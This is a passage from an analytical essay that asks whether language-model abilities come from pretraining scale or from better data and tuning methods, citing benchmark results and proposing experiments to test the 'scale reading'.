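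The next version improved further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base model scored 74.1% on MMLU-Pro, slightly above V4-Pro's 73.5%, while using far fewer parameters per token. DeepSeek had trained it on more diverse data, not all of it text.

Experiments with tighter controls support the same conclusion. *K2-Horizon* compares a standard 32-billion-parameter model with a 36-billion-parameter model that has a new architecture, both trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The second model uses about a seventh as many parameters for each token, but it matched the first or came within a few points of it on every test.

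Yang's dissertation describes a way to improve pretraining on a fixed collection of documents. A model learns to write one document from a related one, such as code from the paper whose method it implements. It then writes many new documents, and the researchers pretrain on these and the originals. They compared this with repeating the original documents for the same amount of computation, using models with 3 and 6 billion parameters. The new method closed up to 60% of the gap between repetition and training on 20 times as many unique documents. Model size and computation were the same as with repetition, so the improvement came from the method.

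The content of pretraining data also affects what later tuning can do. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of the series that included the experiment with invented biographies, finds that a base model should already have the basic skills that post-training builds on. It recommends adding examples early in pretraining that require a model to find and combine information. It says even simple two-step examples should appear well before the model has trained on a trillion tokens.

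Developers now design much of their pretraining data. The K2-Horizon models' pretraining data includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, some of them in the style of instruction tuning. Developers of other models often use tuned models to write such text. When they do, some of the gains that appear to come from pretraining scale come from the earlier post-training of the models that wrote the text.

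A defender of scale can fairly reply that better data and methods make scale more valuable rather than replace it. DeepSeek used much the same methods for both V4 models, and the larger base model scored higher on 22 of the 24 tests. One could also say that halving the computation needed for a given result is as good as doubling the computation. But if every better method counts as more scale, the fourth premise is true by definition and can no longer be used to predict what building larger models will achieve.

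Benchmark scores can rise substantially without more parameters. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems over the period they studied, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. So a small model can now come close to the best scores in mathematics, but larger models keep a clear advantage in knowledge.

Better post-training accounts for only part of the improvement in mathematics. Newer 13-billion-parameter models have often trained on many more tokens than older ones, which is also a form of scale. Zhang and colleagues compared recent models by total pretraining computation and found that the best mathematics scores had risen mainly among models with a lot of it, with little sign of a general improvement among models with less. Computation still seems to limit what tuning can achieve in mathematics,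 but better data and methods have been raising that limit.

### What would count against the scale reading

Yang argues that if 1,000 examples are enough to produce strong reasoning, the base model must already have been able to reason. But if the tuning had failed, someone could have concluded that pretraining hadn't provided the ability, which would also support the view that pretraining sets the limit. Tuning a model and seeing whether it improves therefore can't test this view, because either result would support it.

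Lambert acknowledges part of this problem in Interconnects, writing that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new and that it is often safer to assume the model saw it in pretraining. This is a sensible rule for a developer deciding what to try first, since bringing out an existing skill is usually cheaper than teaching a new one. But a researcher who uses it to interpret results is assuming that the skill came from pretraining rather than testing whether it did.

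The names of the training stages can cause the same problem. *Physics of Language Models* reports that a short period of post-training can't supply missing basic skills. Even tuning the whole model fails unless it lasts about as long as pretraining did, and the paper classifies tuning that long as "effectively continued pretraining". It is useful to know that adding these skills late takes so much training. But if we count any post-training that succeeds as pretraining, the claim that post-training never adds a skill is true by definition.

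One of Yang's experiments shows why the name given to a training stage matters. It used the base version of Llama 3 8B and 265 articles and short books that the model had learned little about. GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens of text about how the people, things and ideas in each one were related, and Yang trained Llama on this text by ordinary next-token prediction. Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the articles, answered without access to them, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original articles alone lowered its accuracy slightly.

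Yang calls this continued pretraining, but the result is hard to credit to pretraining scale whether we use that name or call it post-training. If it is pretraining, then the new knowledge came from pretraining, but scale had almost nothing to do with it, because 455 million tokens is about 0.003% of what Llama 3 had already trained on. If we call it post-training instead, then post-training added knowledge.

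The scale reading can be tested if its defenders commit to predictions in advance. For the first premise, they would have to decide, before anyone tunes the base model, which prompts, how many attempts and what kind of search it is allowed. If the tuned model then reliably solves problems that the base model never solved within those limits, the premise is false for those problems. For the second, they would have to say how much training or information counts as "little". For the third, they would have to predict that larger base models improve more under the same tuning, and accept cases like Llama 2 on MT-Bench as evidence against that prediction.

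Testing the fourth premise requires an experiment that changes the content of the pretraining data while keeping the number of parameters, tokens and operations the same. If the resulting models do equally well after identical tuning, scale probably explains most of what they can do. If one does much better, the choice of data explains much of what it can do.

The K2-Horizon models would suit a cleaner version of the Llama 3 comparison. Four of them, from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, share the same pretraining data, and the developers have released versions saved throughout every stage of training. Researchers could give several sizes the same tuning and measure how much each one gains. They would still have to choose which saved version to start from, because the pretraining data already contains instruction-style examples, and mid-training adds conversations and records of agents at work.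 The K2-Horizon team warns against comparing its mid-training versions directly with other developers' base models, since earlier training on such examples gives them an advantage.
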